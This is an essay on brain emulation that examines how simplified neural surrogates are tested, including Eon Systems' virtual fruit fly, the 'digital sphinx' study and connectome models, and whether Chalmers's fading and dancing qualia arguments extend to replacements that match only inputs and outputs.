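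Some researchers argue that only firing rates carry information. The review *Neural synchrony in cortical networks* discusses a model by Shadlen and Newsome in which a neuron's voltage wanders randomly up to threshold, so the fine timing of the input is lost. According to the review, recordings from living animals cast doubt on this model because they show quiet periods interrupted by large, brief jumps in voltage, as if many inputs had arrived together.

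Some of the apparent noise also comes from movements and stimuli that experimenters didn't control. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from neurons in the mouse cortex that respond to the whiskers. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in brief periods after a whisker touched something. The number of spikes per touch varied less than in a Poisson process and often reached the theoretical minimum. For example, a neuron that averages 0.8 spikes per touch varies least if it fires once on 80 percent of touches and not at all on the rest. This gives a variance of 0.16, compared with 0.8 for a Poisson process. An amount of error that would go unnoticed in other parts of the brain could therefore be conspicuous in this one.

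A single neuron's activity can affect behaviour despite neural noise, since rodents can detect electrical stimulation of one neuron in the whisker area. But the stimulation produced a rapid train of spikes, so it doesn't show that one misplaced spike would affect behaviour.

Noise also has structure that a simplified model may need to reproduce. Revah, Wolf and colleagues (2026) found that the accuracy with which a population encodes information depends on the number and size of its cells and on how long the background noise stays correlated (*Encoding performance of cortical neurons critically depends on their morphological and neurophysiological properties*). Adding independent random numbers at every time step may therefore be a poor substitute for the noise in a real brain.

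The argument's most serious weakness is that noise can hide random errors but not systematic ones. Suppose each neuron in a module fires 10 times a second on average, with Poisson variation, and each neuron in the replacement module fires 10.2 times. One neuron's count over one second has a standard deviation of about 3.2, which hides an error of 0.2. But averaging the counts of 10,000 independent neurons reduces the standard deviation to about 0.03. The error is then more than six times the noise, and cells that receive input from the whole module could respond to it.

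Systematic errors accumulate over time as well. Suppose a synapse changes once a second by a random step of typical size 1, and a simplified learning rule adds an unwanted 0.01 to every step. After n steps, the random changes typically add up to √n and the unwanted ones to 0.01n. The two totals are equal after 10,000 steps, or just under three hours. After a year, the unwanted total is 56 times as large as the random one. Real synapses have limits and corrective processes that would slow or stop this growth, but a frozen or oversimplified model may leave those out too.

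A surrogate can also have no bias on average and still make the same error every time it receives a particular input, such as a daughter's voice. This can happen even when the error is smaller than the noise on any single occasion.

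## How a replacement is tested, and the virtual fly of 2026

A simplified emulation will differ from the original in some ways, so its builders have to measure the differences and decide which ones matter. Linssen and Koene proposed a way to do this for emulations of people. Nobody has built such an emulation, but in March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's brain to a simulated body, which gave researchers a real case to debate.

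### Measuring fidelity

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely an emulation made from scans of a person's brain matches that person's characteristics. They propose measuring it both in the activity of the simulated neurons and in what the emulated person can do.

The tests of network activity cover firing rates, the intervals between spikes, correlations and synchrony between neurons, repeating patterns of spikes, and responses to stimuli. Linssen and Koene see no simple way to compare two systems with so many variables, so each test contributes to an overall score. These tests can also expose errors in the software. A simulation advances in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons may fire together when they shouldn't. This false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter, so a modeller can check for it by rerunning the model with a shorter step.

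Psychologists already use most of the tests of cognition and behaviour. In the N-back task, for example, a person watches a sequence of letters and responds whenever the current letter matches the one N places earlier. Other tests cover vocabulary, planning, dexterity and social understanding. Linssen and Koene would add personal tests, such as recalling specific events from the person's life or answering questions about the person's field of work.

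The emulation should match the person's scores, even where the person did badly. Linssen and Koene expect the emulation of someone with dyslexia to have dyslexia too. Suppose a woman scored 120 on a vocabulary test and 80 on a test of mental arithmetic. An emulation that scores 120 on both is less faithful to her because it is better at arithmetic than she was.

People's scores also vary from one day to the next. If a person's score on each test has a standard deviation of 5 points, the difference between two sittings has a standard deviation of about 7. A gap of 6 points between the person and the emulation on one test is therefore not a sign of a fault. But if the emulation scores an average of 6 points lower across 20 independent tests, the gap is almost four times the standard deviation of that average. A large battery can therefore detect a slight general decline that no single test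 would reveal. The separate scores still matter, because a gain on one test can cancel a loss on another in the average.

Linssen and Koene call even a comprehensive battery of tests a "necessary, but not sufficient" criterion of fidelity. Researchers haven't agreed on which tests an emulation needs, which ones overlap, or what score is good enough. They also can't yet interpret most spike patterns, so it can be unclear what a test of those patterns measures. As with the one-bit memory, a module can pass a long series of tests if none includes the input that exposes its fault.

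Passing every test may not be necessary, either. Linssen and Koene expect that losing a biological body could change someone's personality, desires and goals, so even a perfect emulation might eventually fail personality tests. They suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, before such changes develop.

Linssen and Koene think that if several companies ran emulations, they might sell tiers of fidelity at different prices. An operator could replace all the neurons of one type with a cheaper version while the emulation was running, one brain region at a time. People who could afford only a low tier might live with impairments or develop mental disorders that don't occur in nature. Linssen and Koene therefore want legal standards that include a minimum set of tests. They also want clear rules on liability, since an operator might damage an emulated person by running the emulation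 at low fidelity for a long time.

### A fly brain with one adjustable number

The brain model that Eon used came from Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), who described it in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*. It has 127,400 neurons, with connections taken from an electron-microscope map of a female fly's brain. Every neuron is the same leaky integrate-and-fire model, with a resting and reset voltage of −52 mV, a threshold of −45 mV and a time constant of 20 ms. The input from other neurons, g, takes the place of RI in the equation given earlier and fades with a time constant of 5 ms. When a neuron spikes, g in each neuron it connects to changes after 1.8 ms by

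w = ± 0.275 mV × number of synapses

with a plus sign for excitatory neurons and a minus sign for inhibitory ones.

The input fades faster than the voltage can respond, so a single spike raises the voltage by at most about 16 percent of w. A single spike can make a resting neuron fire only if it arrives through at least about 160 synapses. With weaker connections, several spikes have to arrive close together.

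Shiu and colleagues fitted only one number, the 0.275 mV. They took the others from earlier research on flies, and used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter to decide whether the neuron was excitatory or inhibitory. They chose a value for the fitted number that made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at roughly 80 percent of its maximum rate when they stimulated the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second. MN9 helps a fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) by lifting the largest segment.

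The model then correctly predicted results that had not been used to fit it. In the model, a class of taste neuron called Ir94e inhibited MN9, though not enough to stop it firing when the sugar signal was strong. Researchers had previously thought that these neurons attracted flies to food. Shiu and colleagues tested the model's prediction with optogenetics, in which experimenters genetically alter chosen neurons so that light switches them on or off. Activating the Ir94e neurons made flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution but didn't stop them responding to a strong one.

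Another prediction concerned touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae that make a fly groom. Two groups of them connect directly to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone might suggest that both groups would activate it, but in the model the second group also excites three inhibitory neurons that hold the target neuron back.

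Some of the model's failures probably result from its simplifications. In real flies, activating a cell type called Phantom makes the proboscis extend, but in the model it has no effect. Phantom probably inhibits a neuron that inhibits part of the feeding circuit, so activating Phantom would lift that inhibition. The model can't reproduce this because none of its neurons fire without input, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. The model also failed to reproduce the role of a cell type called Usnea. Shiu and colleagues suspected that Usnea works through neuropeptides, signalling molecules that the model leaves out. When they disrupted the production of neuropeptides in these cells, flies behaved much as they did when Usnea was silenced.

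### What 91 and 95 percent counted

Shiu and colleagues compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments and found that 91 percent were correct. Eon's announcement, which General_Effort reposted as *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*, claimed the model had "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". The higher figure probably comes from one part of the study, a screen of 106 cell types in the feeding region of the brain. For each type, the researchers stimulated the cells in the model 50 times a second and noted whether MN9 fired at all. They then activated the same cells in living flies and watched for the movement that MN9 controls.

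| | Flies made the movement | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| MN9 fired in the model | 10 | 1 |
| MN9 did not fire in the model | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 percent. Most types had no effect on the proboscis, so predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 percent. The stronger evidence for the model is that it found 10 of the 14 types that do cause movement, with only one false alarm.

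Without the screen, Shiu and colleagues put the model's accuracy at 84 percent. If all 106 types counted towards the total of 164, this figure covers 58 predictions. An accuracy of 84 percent is still good for a model with identical neurons and one fitted number. But the predictions were mostly yes-or-no, about whether a neuron responds or whether activating or silencing it changes a simple reflex. Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate. Neither percentage measures how much of a fly's behaviour the model can reproduce.

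They also randomly shuffled the connection strengths to check whether the result depended on the wiring. Sugar input at 100 spikes a second activated MN9 in every simulation with the real strengths, but in only 1 out of 100 with shuffled strengths. This is good evidence that the pattern of connections matters, but the comparison favours the real wiring, because the researchers had set the fitted number to make MN9 respond to exactly this input. A stricter test would be to adjust that number separately for each shuffled network and then check whether any of those networks also made the other predictions correctly.

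The exact value of the fitted number mattered less. Raising or lowering it by 30 percent, with some adjustment of the sensory input, left accuracy at 88 and 85 percent. The model's assumption that the neurotransmitter glutamate always inhibits neurons mattered more for some results. In flies, glutamate can excite or inhibit them. When Shiu and colleagues made it excitatory instead, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model.

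### A body for the brain model

Eon put this brain model into NeuroMechFly, a simulated body with 87 joints that moves according to simulated physics. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust from its antennae, walks on and eats. According to the Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, posts about the demonstration drew millions of views, and Eon's chief executive appeared to confirm on X that the company had uploaded a fly.

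Eon Systems explained how its virtual fly worked in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Events in the virtual world activate particular sensory neurons in the brain model. For example, touching sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae. The brain model runs for 15 ms of simulated time. The software then converts the activity of a few neurons into commands for the body, which moves for 15 ms and so changes what the fly senses next. The company notes that updating every 15 ms may be too slow for some behaviours.

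Most of the neurons the software reads are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain towards the body. Two of them, DNa01 and DNa02, control steering, and oDN1 controls forward speed. Others trigger grooming, and the motor neuron MN9 triggers feeding. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, and they often work in groups.

In a living fly, roughly 15,000 neurons in the ventral nerve cord, the insect equivalent of a spinal cord, help turn these signals into coordinated leg movements. Eon's fly has no model of the nerve cord. Instead, it uses controllers already trained to imitate the movements of real flies. The brain model in effect sends them commands to walk forward or turn left, and they compute the movements of each leg. These controllers are looser substitutes than the surrogates in earlier sections, because they were trained on how flies move and not on the signals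 that enter and leave the nerve cord.

Eon compares its method to predicting a car's movements from the steering wheel, accelerator and brake without simulating the engine. That is reasonable for predicting where the fly will go. But it also means the leg movements, the most lifelike part of the video, are not evidence that the brain model is accurate.

Eon acknowledged this and many other limits. The brain model leaves out the branches of neurons and most of their ion channels. Learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing, so the simulated fly can't respond to food differently after a meal. Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly each event should stimulate the sensory neurons and how strongly each descending neuron should affect the body. They also fed activity from a separate published model of the fly's visual system into the brain model, but they call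 this activity somewhat "decorative" because it has little influence on what the simulated fly does. Eon says the demonstration doesn't prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

The Carboncopies Foundation, the research organisation where Linssen and Koene work, argues that a body with built-in skills can hide a brain model's mistakes. If the controllers turn almost any signal into a normal step, viewers will see a walking fly even when the signal is wrong. The virtual world may also be too simple to show whether the brain model is choosing between actions, since there may be only one sensible action at each moment. The foundation suggests that a random signal generator, or a model of another animal's brain, could produce similar behaviour through the same body. It offered this as an illustration and did not test it on Eon's fly.

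Carboncopies also says that reaching the food is the wrong measure of success, for the same reason that Linssen and Koene define fidelity as correspondence. It wants the simulated neurons to fire in the same patterns, sequences and rhythms as those of a living fly. They can't match every spike for long, because small differences grow quickly in a brain. More practically, the foundation suggests checking for known features of fly brains, such as the group of neurons that acts as an internal compass. It also asks whether an upload carries a particular individual's memories, and calls a system without them a generic model.

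### A worm's brain in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington showed in *The digital sphinx* that a simulated fly body can walk realistically when connected to a model of the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. The worm has 302 neurons and no legs.

The researchers based the strengths of the worm's connections on its connectome and kept them fixed. They fed random combinations of the fly body's 148 sensor signals, which reported the angles of its legs and body and how these were changing, into the worm's 82 sensory neurons. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces at the fly's joints. The researchers trained only this network, using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and adjusts itself to earn a higher score. The score rewarded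 it for moving like real walking flies, and training produced highly realistic walking.

A controller mainly needs the legs' current positions to compute their next movement. The worm network receives that information in scrambled form and passes some of it on, and the trained network can learn to unscramble it. Brunton and colleagues suggest that a randomly connected network would work just as well as the worm's. They conclude that lifelike behaviour is possible without biological accuracy, and describe their model as scientifically meaningless.

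The journal *eLife* published comments from three reviewers with the paper. They agreed with its warning but had doubts about how far it went. One pointed out that Brunton and colleagues had not tested their claim about random networks, and asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome or some other simple system. The reviewer added that imitating a short stretch of walking may not be difficult, so researchers may learn little about any brain model from its success at the task.

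The other two reviewers questioned whether the model was meaningless. Worms move by bending their bodies rhythmically, and fly walking is rhythmic too, so the trained network might have used real rhythm-producing circuits in the worm. One of them expected it to be harder to get a worm's connectome to produce other behaviours, such as navigating by sight. That reviewer also asked how the researchers could have discovered that their model was bad if they hadn't known from the start. With a fly connectome in place of the worm's and properly connected senses, the walking might have looked the same, and the video would not have shown whether the connectome was contributing anything.

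So the experiment shows that realistic walking is weak evidence for a brain model when a trained network connects the brain to the legs. It doesn't show that Eon's brain model is wrong. That model's feeding and grooming circuits had passed separate tests, without a trained interface, before Eon connected it to a virtual body.

How closely the sphinx resembles Eon's fly depends on how Eon connected the parts, and accounts differ. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to connect the parts and trained the networks to walk like a fly. Eon describes connections chosen by hand and walking controllers trained by imitation. It mentions reinforcement learning as another way to set the connections, but doesn't say it used that method. Part of the disagreement may be about terminology, since reinforcement learning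 can train a controller to imitate, as it did in the sphinx. But the accounts conflict over how the brain and body were connected. If Eon set those connections by hand, its fly had less opportunity than the sphinx to learn to compensate for a bad brain model, although the controllers could still hide the model's mistakes.

Srinivas Turaga, a researcher at the Janelia Research Campus, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. He added that Eon hadn't published enough detail for others to tell whether its model was more accurate than a random one. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and now works at Eon, partly agreed with the critics. He accepted that the system was not a full copy of a fly and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

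### Fly brains that play video games

A more complete map became available on 3 September 2026. In *A connectomics milestone* (2026), Januszewski and Jain announced a connectome of a male fruit fly with more than 166,000 neurons and 125 million synaptic connections. It includes the nerve cord, so researchers can now trace paths from the senses through the brain to the neurons that move the body. A future virtual fly could replace trained walking controllers with a model of these cells, but the modeller would still have to work out how the cells and muscles behave.

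Within days, programmers had connected the map to video games. Leong (2026), in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain*, describes versions that play *Doom*, *Super Mario 64* and *Beat Saber*. Leong argues that these versions show the map is useful in practice, but their details give less reason for confidence.

The *Doom* project, by the programmer Alex Wormuth, turns each frame of the game into 3,335 brightness signals and 811 colour signals for the simulated fly's light-sensing cells. It converts the activity of other neurons into commands to move, turn and shoot. When the player's character gets hurt, the program stimulates two dopamine neurons, which changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the part of the brain that flies use for learning. According to *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, on the Russian gaming site PlayGround.ru, Wormuth warned that there was no evidence yet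 that the model learns to survive longer. An earlier version had failed to learn a conditioned response in tests.

Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the source code he could find for the demonstrations and concluded that most of them don't contain a full loop from sensation to movement. In one demonstration, the fly plays *Beat Saber*, a game in which players hit blocks in time to music. Its creator said that the system was overtrained on one piece of music and couldn't play others. The system also made little use of what the fly was supposed to be seeing. It may have learned a sequence of movements that fits one song, and almost any network with enough varied activity could supply the timing.

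### Controls for a sound test

In all these cases, the strength of the evidence from a pass depends on how likely a wrong model would be to pass the same test. Suppose a correct model passes with probability p and a wrong one with probability q. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is correct by p/q. If p is close to 1, a pass multiplies the odds by about 100 when wrong models pass 1 percent of the time, but by only about 1.05 when they pass 95 percent of the time. Researchers can estimate q by putting deliberately wrong models through the same test as controls.

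The simplest control is to shuffle the wiring. Shiu and colleagues did this, and *A Single-Cell Level and Connectome-Derived Computational Model of the Drosophila Brain* makes the same kind of comparison for a network of 20,089 fly neurons. A thorough shuffle may produce a network that barely responds to anything, which the real wiring can easily outperform. Keeping the number of connections each neuron has, and changing only which neurons they lead to, makes a harder comparison. If the model has a trained interface, researchers should also retrain that interface for every shuffled network with the same effort, because otherwise the real wiring has an unfair advantage.

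Comparing a fly connectome with another species' wiring tests whether a behaviour depends on anything particular to flies. Comparing it only with shuffled networks may not show this, because they may lack features that nearly all nervous systems share, such as circuits that produce rhythms. If a fly connectome beats shuffled networks but does not beat a worm connectome, the behaviour probably depends on those shared features. The digital sphinx didn't include this comparison, because Brunton and colleagues did not run a fly connectome through the same training.

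Lesions test whether the parts of a model do the same jobs as the parts of the brain. Researchers silence a neuron in the model and the same neuron in the animal, then compare the effects. Shiu and colleagues did this for flies' response to water. Their model predicted that silencing six cell types would reduce the response and that silencing five others wouldn't. The predictions were correct for five of the first group and four of the second. In Eon's fly, silencing the neuron that triggers grooming would prove little, since the engineers assigned it that job. Silencing neurons several steps earlier, where only the connectome determines what happens, would be more useful.

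A replacement should be tested under new conditions, because a fitted model can fail outside the range of its data. Shiu and colleagues provide a modest example: they set the one number they fitted using sugar alone, then tested the model on sugar mixed with bitter substances. For a virtual fly, experimenters could present dust and food together, or block its path, and compare its choices with those of real flies. They should choose these tests after the model is finished, so that nobody can tune it to pass them.

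Finally, researchers need to compare activity inside the model with recordings from the animal, both during a task and at other times. But recordings can mislead too. Silencing two cell types, Bract and Roundup, made flies less likely to respond to water, although earlier recordings had detected no response to water in either type. Shiu and colleagues think the recordings may have been less sensitive than the behavioural test. A mismatch between a model and a recording may therefore come from an error in the recording, and lesions can help show which is wrong.

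Even a model that passed all these tests might match flies in general without matching any particular fly. Shiu and colleagues took their wiring from one fly and tested the predictions on others, because mapping the first fly's brain had required cutting it into thin slices. Januszewski and Jain expect that comparing the male and female connectomes, in regions that are similar in both sexes, will begin to show how much individuals vary. An emulation of a person would have to match one individual much more closely than these models match a single fly. If the scan destroys the brain, researchers have to do any tests and recordings beforehand, and can't check anything they missed afterwards.

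## The argument from gradual replacement

Comparing a brain model's behaviour and activity with an animal's does not directly show whether the model has experiences. Philosophers call the felt qualities of experience, such as the throb of a headache, qualia. In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers gave the best-known argument that a brain would keep its qualia if somebody gradually replaced its neurons with electronics. His replacement parts copy the brain's organisation, so it is less clear that his argument covers a surrogate, which copies only a module's inputs and outputs.

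### Organisational invariance

Chalmers defends the principle of organisational invariance, which is that if a system has conscious experiences, then any system with the same functional organisation, at a fine enough grain, has experiences of exactly the same kind. Specifying a functional organisation means listing the components, the possible states of each, and the rules by which the components' states and the inputs determine the next states and the outputs. The material of the components doesn't matter. The two systems must also be in corresponding states, since someone asleep doesn't share the experiences of a twin who is awake. Chalmers calls systems that meet both conditions functional isomorphs.

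This is a match in organisation. For Chalmers, the description of that organisation must be detailed enough to determine what the system is able and disposed to do.

If the principle is true, it rules out absent qualia, where an isomorph of a conscious person experiences nothing, and inverted qualia, where the isomorph is conscious but experiences, say, blue whenever the original would experience red. As an example of absent qualia, Ned Block suggested that the population of China could organise itself like a brain, and thought it bizarre that this would produce a mind. Chalmers doesn't trust intuition about such cases, because it seems just as strange that 10¹¹ neurons should produce experience, and they do.

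He accepts that absent and inverted qualia may be logically possible, but he claims that the actual laws of nature exclude them. He offers his thought experiments as reasons to find the alternatives implausible, not as proof.

### Fading qualia

The first thought experiment is about absent qualia. Its steps are:

1. If absent qualia are possible, there could be a silicon isomorph of a conscious person that experiences nothing. Chalmers calls it Robot.
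2. A long series of small replacements connects the person to Robot, and the functional organisation stays the same throughout.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must either stop abruptly or fade.
4. An abrupt stop is very implausible, because replacing one neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience.
5. Fading is also implausible, because someone in the middle of the series would be conscious and rational but wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
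6. So absent qualia are probably impossible.

First, a chip replaces one neuron. Tiny transducers convert incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones for the chip, and convert its output back. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can exchange digital signals directly. The silicon region grows until no neurons remain.

Chalmers calls the person in the middle Joe and imagines him at a basketball game. Joe says the uniforms are bright red and yellow, the crowd is deafening and his head is throbbing. If qualia fade, he experiences only pale pink, a distant rumble and a slight twinge. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but so does their ability to see and hear, whereas Joe can still tell apart every shade he could before.

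Some blind patients insist that they can see, a condition called Anton syndrome. Chalmers replies that damage has impaired how these patients form beliefs, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. Block objects that Joe's introspection is failing completely, which could reasonably count as a malfunction too. Denying this because Joe is functionally normal would assume that only functional organisation matters, which is the point at issue.

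People often retell the argument in a weaker form. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents it as an induction: replacing one neuron makes a negligible difference, so the person stays conscious, and the same holds for every later replacement. Similar reasoning would show that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never turns a heap into something else. Chalmers's version avoids this mistake because it allows for gradual change and gives a separate reason for rejecting the intermediate cases.

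The fourth step depends on an assumption about natural laws. Chalmers says that in all known fundamental laws one quantity depends continuously on another, so a sudden loss of experience would be unlike anything else in nature. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, discusses a reply by Sebastián and Martínez, who suppose that the vividness of experience, H, follows

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

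where L depends on the number of active neurons. If L is slightly above −0.25, vividness can hold steady at about 0.7. If L drops just below −0.25, the only steady level is zero, so one more replacement could extinguish a fairly vivid experience although the equation contains no discontinuity. Mogensen answers that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation. Even if it did, H would still pass through every value between 0.7 and zero on its way down.

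### Earlier versions and Searle's telling

Chalmers credits earlier versions of the scenario to Zenon Pylyshyn, Steven Savitt and Tom Cuda. They appeared during a dispute over John Searle's claim that running the right program is not enough for a mind. Pylyshyn's *The 'causal power' of machines* (1980) was a commentary published alongside Searle's original article. Savitt's version appeared in the same journal in 1982, and Cuda published *Against neural chauvinism* in 1985. *What Is It Like to Be a Brain Simulation?* (2014) describes a similar thought experiment by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who thought that experience would not change if electronic neurons with the same input-output behaviour replaced biological ones.

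Searle told the story differently in 1992. As silicon replaces more of the patient's brain, he finds that he is losing his sight. Doctors hold up a red object, and he wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice say that he sees a red object. His consciousness shrinks to nothing while his behaviour stays normal. In this version, the patient is right about what is happening to his experience but can't say so.

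Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce these new beliefs. The remaining neurons behave as they would have without the replacement, and the chips do what the missing neurons would have done. The patient would have to go from enjoying the game to silent horror without any corresponding change in the system's organisation.

According to *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, who defend the integrated information theory of consciousness, are committed to the view that experience would gradually fade. In the paper's own version of the thought experiment, which is closer to brain emulation, nanobots replace neurons but only relay signals, while software elsewhere simulates the replaced neurons.

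### Dancing qualia

The fading qualia argument can't rule out inverted qualia. If the isomorph sees blue where the person sees red, the systems between them may see something intermediate. Their experiences can be just as vivid and contain just as many distinctions as they claim, so none of them has to be badly wrong about its own experience.

Chalmers therefore uses a second thought experiment. Suppose a person sees red, his silicon isomorph sees blue, and ten equal stages of replacement turn one into the other. Red and blue differ too much for ten unnoticeable changes to span the difference, so at least one stage must change the experience noticeably. The systems before and after that stage differ in no more than a tenth of their parts but have noticeably different experiences.

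Now a surgeon builds the silicon circuit that makes the difference and installs it in the first person's head as a backup. The neural and silicon circuits receive the same inputs, so their states stay in step, and a switch determines which of them affects the rest of the brain. Flipping the switch should make an apple on the desk look blue to him instead of red, and flipping it repeatedly should make the colours "dance". But the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way, so he doesn't notice any change, even if he is staring at the apple. Chalmers considers this extremely implausible.

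The dancing qualia argument also applies to absent qualia if the switch makes an experience alternate between vivid and faint. Chalmers first thought it was the stronger of his two arguments, but according to Mogensen he now prefers the fading qualia argument.

He also mentions several loopholes. The switch test can't rule out differences too small to notice, or changes at the edge of vision where the person isn't attending. The replaced part can't be too large, because switching half the brain might create a new person who has nothing to compare. A circuit that runs much faster or slower than the brain can't take over from the neurons, so applying the test to a slow emulation requires imagining a version that runs at normal speed.

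### From isomorphs to surrogates

Chalmers leaves some room for coarser replacements. He uses individual neurons as his example but adds that "a coarser level might also work". The only condition he gives for the first chip to leave the organisation unchanged is that it has "the right input/output function". But he never replaces a whole region with something that matches only its inputs and outputs. When he goes on to larger groups, every neuron gets its own chip, and the chips interact as the neurons did. The backup circuit in the second argument is also an isomorph of the circuit it replaces.

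A surrogate for a brain region might still meet Chalmers's definition of fine-grained organisation. He requires a description fine enough to determine behaviour, but even a very coarse division of the brain can do that if each part has enough states. For example, one could treat the whole visual cortex as a single component with an enormous number of states. Mogensen also says in a note that coarser replacements might preserve behavioural capacities, and therefore fine-grained organisation as Chalmers defines it.

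Treating a module as one component makes the requirement very weak. If the module starts in a known state and involves no randomness, its later states depend only on its inputs. A complete lookup table needs a record of those inputs to find the right entry, and that record also determines what state the original module would be in. Each record therefore corresponds to one state of the module, and whenever the module would change state, the record changes to one that corresponds to the new state.

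In the simplest kind of machine defined in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers 2012), the internal state has no parts. By that definition, the table and the module implement the same machine. In a more complex kind, the state is a list of substates, each belonging to a separate part of the physical system, and the parts have to affect one another in the right pattern. Chalmers notes that this condition is much stricter. If the parts are neurons, the table fails it because nothing in the table corresponds to any individual neuron.

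So the principle covers surrogates only if its grain can be very coarse, rather than close to that of neurons. But it would then cover too much, because a description that treats the entire brain as one component also determines behaviour. The principle would therefore apply to a lookup table controlling a whole body, a case philosophers have used as an objection to this kind of view.

The reasoning behind the principle may still apply to them. Both thought experiments rely on the person's judgements and reports staying the same. When a surrogate exactly matches a module's inputs and outputs, the rest of the brain carries on as it would have, so nothing outside the module can reveal a difference. Zuboff, in *What Is a Mind?*, makes this argument about a visual cortex replaced with a "gadget" of wires and transistors, which need only have the same input-output relationship with the rest of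 the brain. If vision had changed, he says, the person might have remarked on it, and we know that he won't. Zuboff concludes that the experience must be the same and considers the alternative absurd, whereas Chalmers would call it only implausible.

Chalmers's argument is less persuasive when extended to surrogates. Each step in his series is a small change. A modeller could also expand a surrogate one neuron at a time, but the best surrogate for 1,001 neurons may have nothing in common internally with the best one for 1,000. If experience vanished at that step, a large physical change would have caused it, so no strange law of nature would be needed to explain it. The reply to Searle is also weaker. An isomorph has no room for hidden beliefs because its organisation is the same as the original's, but a surrogate's internal states can be quite different.

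### Vision, pain and judgement

How much these losses matter depends on what the replaced module did. In one of Zuboff's examples, a surgeon secretly replaces only the left half of someone's visual cortex, which handles the right side of the visual field. The patient can then compare the two sides of a page. If the right side now looked completely different to him, he would still have to judge the two sides alike. It is hard to believe he would miss such a change, because everything he uses to compare, remember and judge is still his own tissue.

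However, even if the experience is unchanged, this doesn't show that the surrogate produces any of it. The visual cortex may only prepare signals for other regions whose activity constitutes the experience. Replacing it would then be like replacing part of the eye. Other theories place visual experience in the visual cortex itself. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme attributes it to signals that circulate locally at the back of the brain. If he is right, a surrogate without that circulation could remove the patient's visual experience without changing anything the patient says about it. As Mogensen points out, people may be unable to report local activity of this kind, so Lamme's theory also casts doubt on Chalmers's assumption that rational people judge their experiences correctly.

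Suppose, for simplicity, that one region makes pain unpleasant and others register its location and strength. If a surrogate replaces that region, the person still winces, begs for the pain to stop and dreads its return. The surrogate preserves the unpleasantness if it consists of these effects on attention, action and learning. But if unpleasantness consists of activity inside the region, the person now has a sensation that isn't unpleasant and sincerely calls it agony. This seems even harder to accept than an unnoticed change of colour, because it is difficult to say what makes a pain awful apart from how much the person minds it.

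But Zuboff's comparison doesn't work as well for pain. He argues that a change in half the visual field would clash with the other half and with visual memories, and that only a total, systematic change could seem to avoid such a clash. If a single region supplies the unpleasantness of every pain, including remembered and imagined ones, replacing it would cause that kind of total change, leaving the person with no normal pain to compare with the new one.

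A system that forms judgements about experience is a harder case still. Suppose its surrogate sends the speech and memory systems the signal for "that's bright red" whenever the original would have. When the visual cortex was replaced, a loss of experience would have left the person's own judgement working but mistaken, which Chalmers finds implausible. Here the person's own judging system has been replaced. If making a judgement only requires having the right effects on the rest of the brain, the surrogate makes judgements and the argument still works. If it also requires the right kind of internal processing, there may be no judgement to be mistaken. Chalmers finds Robot's false claims less troubling than Joe's because Robot has no conscious subject who could be wrong.

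A surrogate for this system could also produce Anna's reports without holding the beliefs they express. Suppose engineers train a network to predict what Anna would say about her experiences. It might model her from the outside, as a novelist works out what a character would say. Zuboff excludes pretence in his example because the parts of the brain that would do the pretending are outside the gadget and haven't changed. That reasoning works when the visual cortex is replaced, but not when the replaced module includes those parts.

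Even if surrogates are harmless in one sensory region after another, it doesn't follow that they are harmless everywhere. Zuboff thinks it does, because the same reasoning applies to each piece of brain. But that reasoning assumes that the rest of the brain could register a change, and this assumption becomes less convincing as surrogates replace the systems for memory, comparison and judgement.

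### Are unchanged reports evidence?

Eric Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, objects that we should not trust introspection in this scenario, because the replacements exactly reproduce the signals it normally relies on. The person would therefore notice no change whether or not consciousness faded.

Comparing how likely the person's report is under each hypothesis, as with the fly models, also shows that it is no evidence either way. If the replacement is exact, he reports no change with probability 1 whether his experience survives or disappears, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Chalmers says that if somebody performed the switch experiment, the subject's report of a constant red would be hard to dispute seriously. Schwitzgebel's objection undermines that claim, because the report would confirm only that the engineers had matched the circuit properly.

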